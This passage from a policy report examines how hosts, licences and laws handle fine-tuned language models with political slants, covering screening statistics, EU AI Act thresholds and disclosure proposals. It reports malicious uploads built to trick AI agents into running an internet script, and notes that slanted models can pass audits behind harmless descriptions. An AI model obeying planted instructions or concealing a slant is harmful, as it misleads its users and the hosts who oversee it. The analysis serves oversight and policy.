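A host with many models can't investigate each one closely, so it would need a quick automated test first. Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if harmful models are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, 100 of them harmful, and the test catches 90% of the harmful models and flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
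|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags (1.8%) are correct. The test is still informative, because a flagged model is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But spending half an hour on each flagged model would take a person more than 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

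Even if the test caught all 100 harmful models, the share of correct flags would rise only to 2%. Reducing false alarms matters much more. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 harmless models, a rate of 0.09%. None of the audits described above has measured a false-alarm rate that low.

The assumed 90% detection rate is also generous. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded 58% of the time after a long investigation with ten guesses. At that rate, the test would miss 42 of the 100 harmful models instead of 10.

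A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it would flag 81 of the 90 harmful models again, along with about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones. About a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. A third such test would leave about 73 harmful and 12 harmless models, so around 85% of the flags would be correct, but the site would have missed 27 harmful models across the three tests.

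It is hard to find two tests whose mistakes are unrelated. If two stance tests use the same judge model, both may wrongly flag the same satirical chatbot as extremist. A stance test and a comparison of internal activity should share fewer mistakes, because the first depends on what the model writes and the second on how training changed the model. Running the stance test on all 100,000 models would cost about $330,000, at $3.30 each, and the activity comparison would then be needed only for the 5,085 models that the stance test flagged.

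The site could also begin with a smaller group, such as models that their publishers advertise as uncensored. If this group had 3,500 models, including half of the harmful ones, the same test would flag 45 harmful models and about 173 harmless ones. About one flag in five would then be correct after a single round. The site would never test the other 50 harmful models, which could include the ones most relevant here, because a model trained to slant its answers can still refuse the requests that models ordinarily refuse and carry a harmless description.

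## Hosting rules, licences and law

Hugging Face doesn't forbid models with political opinions. Its content policy bans hate speech, terrorist content, deliberate deception and malicious code, among other things. Uploaders must also take steps to minimise the risk that others will use their files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, the company can remove or disable files and suspend or close accounts, and a user who objects can complain to the company or to a certified dispute body. Hugging Face has reserved the power to moderate other content as machine learning changes, so it could add a rule about ideology later.

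### What hosts remove

Whether the policy prohibits an altered model depends in large part on what its maker intended. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy as prohibiting content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A model that never refuses can help a hacker or a crime novelist, and its maker may not have designed it for either.

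In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered other models that didn't refuse requests, and that other accounts still advertised models for offensive hacking. The company didn't answer when he asked why it had removed one and not the others. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told him that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone was different. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the groundwork for removing refusals, said he felt torn.

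GitHub bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using language models to create violent extremist propaganda. To decide whether a project breaks the rule, it looks at the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links. When a user asked about a draft of the policy, GitHub replied that it would generally allow uncensored models for research but not projects made specifically for disinformation.

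Hosts can apply such rules quickly, but mostly against people who describe their models honestly. An extremist group would probably keep its model online longer by calling it a history tutor than by describing it accurately.

Enforcement has also been uneven in political cases. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, the company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder defended one removal partly by saying that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of a separate piece of software.

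Removing a model from a hosting site stops new downloads there but doesn't delete existing copies. In November 2026, the company Malspark found five malicious uploads on Hugging Face. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three were meant to trick AI agents into running a script from the internet. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. One of the files was still available on another host, Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads.

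Users may also organise to keep banned models available. When the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, its users copied the models to Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes.

### Licences and teachers' terms

Developers can attach conditions to a model's weights through a licence, though some attach very few. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people alter and sell the model for almost any purpose. Meta's licence for Llama 3 includes a use policy that forbids creating disinformation, so CopyCop's probable use of an altered Llama would breach it. Meta could end the network's right to use the model, but the copy on its servers would keep working. To sue, a developer would first have to identify the user, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

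The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. It exempts providers of general-purpose models from some paperwork if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is among the most powerful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a licence does not qualify if, for example, it allows only research use. A licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, but the restrictions must be proportionate and non-discriminatory. A clause against custom models for one political party would be hard to defend as non-discriminatory.

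The terms of commercial teacher models are stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, whatever values those models have. OpenAI has also prohibited content that could unduly influence elections, including political rhetoric at scale. Both companies can close the accounts of customers who break these terms, but the terms bind only people who accept them. Someone who finds a dataset of AI-written answers online has usually not agreed to the teacher developer's terms, and using an open-weight teacher requires no account.

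Outsiders have had little information about how developers enforce their terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that ten leading developers all disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules.

### The one-third threshold

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A person who modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether

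computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so a modifier would have to use more than a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23, to cross the threshold. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original figure use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^23 for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk.

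The table compares these thresholds with the poetic assistant from the cost estimate.

| | Operations | Multiple of the poetic assistant's training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the poetic assistant | 9 × 10^17 | 1 |
| Training it and generating its data with a 70-billion-parameter teacher | 3.7 × 10^18 | 4 |
| Fixed threshold, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 37,000 |
| One third of Llama 3.1's training | 2.4 × 10^23 | 270,000 |
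| Fixed threshold, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 million |

Reaching the threshold for Llama would take about 222,000 H100 hours and cost roughly $780,000 at $3.53 an hour. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Fifty examples were enough to shift GPT-4.1's politics, so any limit low enough to cover such a small change would also cover almost every hobbyist and company that fine-tunes a model. The duties also have little to do with values. Providers, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of training content, which might reveal that a dataset was slanted, but none of the duties requires balance.

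### EU rules on disclosure and manipulation

Someone who offers an AI service can have duties under the AI Act even if they are far below the computing threshold. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers AI systems such as chatbots and has no such threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that modifies an existing system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system.

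| What someone does with an altered model | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights or a LoRA file as open source | None, though the Commission encourages safeguards |
| Runs a public chatbot under their own name | Tell users that they are talking to an AI, and add machine-readable marks to its output |
| Runs a website of unreviewed AI-written articles on politics | Label the articles visibly |
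| Uses a chatbot in a purely personal, non-professional capacity | None |

Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. National authorities enforce most of these rules. Fines can be up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

A publisher doesn't have to label an article if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, including its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A quick spelling check doesn't count as review. The exception doesn't require balance, so an editor can honestly approve an accurate article that presents only one side. The labelling duty also covers publishers outside the EU who expect their articles to be used there, although an EU regulator would find it hard to collect a fine from a network run from Moscow.

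None of these rules requires anyone to disclose a slant. A chatbot that favours one party complies with Article 50 if it tells users it is an AI and marks its output as AI-generated.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. According to DLA Piper (2025), it covers a system that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that it covers harm to groups as well as individuals.

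A regulator would have a strong case for applying this ban to a model that misled diabetics into giving up insulin. The case would be weak for a model that moved users five points towards one party's budget, as in the trial by Fisher and colleagues, because the regulator would have to show that the change was likely to cause significant harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) also describes the ban as much narrower than the labelling duties.

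Political campaigns will also face the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which cover systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. These rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

### Large developers and public services

The best-known American state laws target companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 100 million times the amount used to train the poetic assistant. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe similar laws in two other states. China's 2023 rules on generative AI instead apply to companies that offer their services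 to the public.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
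| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
| China, Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Control content, and register and assess services that could sway public opinion | August 2023 |

The American laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and their main duties would not apply to a small actor. They also have little indirect effect, because a developer can publish an excellent safety framework and still release weights that anyone can fine-tune.

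China regulates a model's values directly. AI services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the state. Officials can use these rules to stop extremist chatbots, but also chatbots that support a banned religion or an opposition party. The rules don't cover someone who fine-tunes a model and never offers it to the public.

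### Training and conduct

Most laws that apply to harmful models concern what people do with them. Training a model to talk like a bank employee is probably legal, but using it to trick customers out of their savings is fraud. Prosecutors can prove the fraud without knowing whether a model, a script or a person wrote the messages.

Rules on incitement and impersonation can also be applied without examining how a model was trained. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. In 2024, a political consultant used an imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage voting in New Hampshire. The US communications regulator fined him $6 million and did not have to examine how the voice model was trained.

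Covert foreign influence is different because the same article can be legal or illegal depending on who is behind it. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires many people who do political work for a foreign government to register and label their material. If no foreign government is involved, an American may publish the same article without doing either.

Laws on conduct have the advantage of not restricting research or private experiments, but they usually apply only after someone has acted, and investigators have to find that person. They may also fail to cover a domestic company whose chatbot quietly favours one political party without lying or impersonating anyone.

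Lawmakers sometimes ban a type of system. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists a ban, in effect since December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers could define these systems by their output because that output is harmful in itself. They would have more trouble defining a ban by ideology, since a model that argues against immigration could serve a legal party's campaign or a violent group's recruitment.

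### The case for and against custom values

Most of the models in *PoliticsBench* leaned liberal as released, so preventing people from customising a model doesn't make it neutral. If only large companies could choose a model's values, everyone else would have to accept their choices. A Catholic school may want a tutor that explains Church teaching as a believer would, and a small party may want an assistant that argues its case as well as a human volunteer would. Such a model costs a few hundred dollars, so groups too small to interest an AI company can afford one.

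Free-speech law supports much of this. People may publish party newspapers and religious textbooks, including ones that others find offensive. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". However, European states can ban some speech that American law protects, such as Holocaust denial. It is less clear whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a US federal judge declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech.

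A hidden slant makes a chatbot unlike a party newspaper, whose readers know who publishes it and can compare it with a rival. The chatbot's user may see only one answer, in private, and mistake it for neutral information. Its owner can also serve many users at once, and opponents may never see the claims they would need to rebut.

A slanted model may harm other people even if its user knows about the slant and likes it. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics model often gave extreme answers about Jewish people. A free-market institute could order an economics tutor in good faith and get one that insults people who had no part in the decision. That risk is a good reason to require testing before a public release, though not a strong one for banning free-market tutors.

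Together, these arguments support leaving people free to train models on lawful views while acting against deception and harm to others. They also suggest that a public service should have stronger obligations to its users than a private experimenter has to anyone.

### Disclosing a model's origin and slant

One middle course is to require anyone who offers an altered model to the public to publish:

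- the original model and the person or organisation responsible for the new version
- the source of the training examples, including any teacher model
- the constitution or other statement of the intended values
- the results of a stance test before and after training

Testing both versions would cost only $6.60 at the earlier estimate. Moderators' work would also be easier, because they could judge whether the description was accurate instead of whether the ideology was acceptable. Hosts would have to promise not to remove lawful models just because their makers admitted to a slant, since otherwise makers would have a reason to hide it.

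An executive order of July 2025 directs US federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers have not deliberately built in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which shows how politicians can write their own views into a definition of neutrality.

A general disclosure law would be harder to defend in an American court. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and a volunteer who publishes a political model could make a similar argument. American courts accept required factual statements in advertising more readily than required opinions, so a law might more easily require "We trained this model on our party's manifesto" than "This model is biased", which may be disputed.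 Anonymity also protects dissidents and members of persecuted minorities, so a public service might register its owner's name with a regulator instead of publishing it.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's trial, a warning about bias reduced the influence of a slanted model but did not eliminate it, and disclosure would probably have the same effect. A label may matter more when people are choosing a chatbot than when they are already talking to it. It doesn't help people who read the model's output in an unlabelled post on another site.

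Parties, churches and businesses with a reputation to protect would mostly comply with the rule. Some honest makers would misdescribe their models because they didn't know about a slant, as may have happened with the Ukrainian model Lapa, and a stance test would help them. Covert influence operations, fraudsters and anonymous uploaders would ignore the rule or lie. Audits would miss some of the lies, but a host that caught one could remove the model for the false description without proving what its maker meant to do with it.
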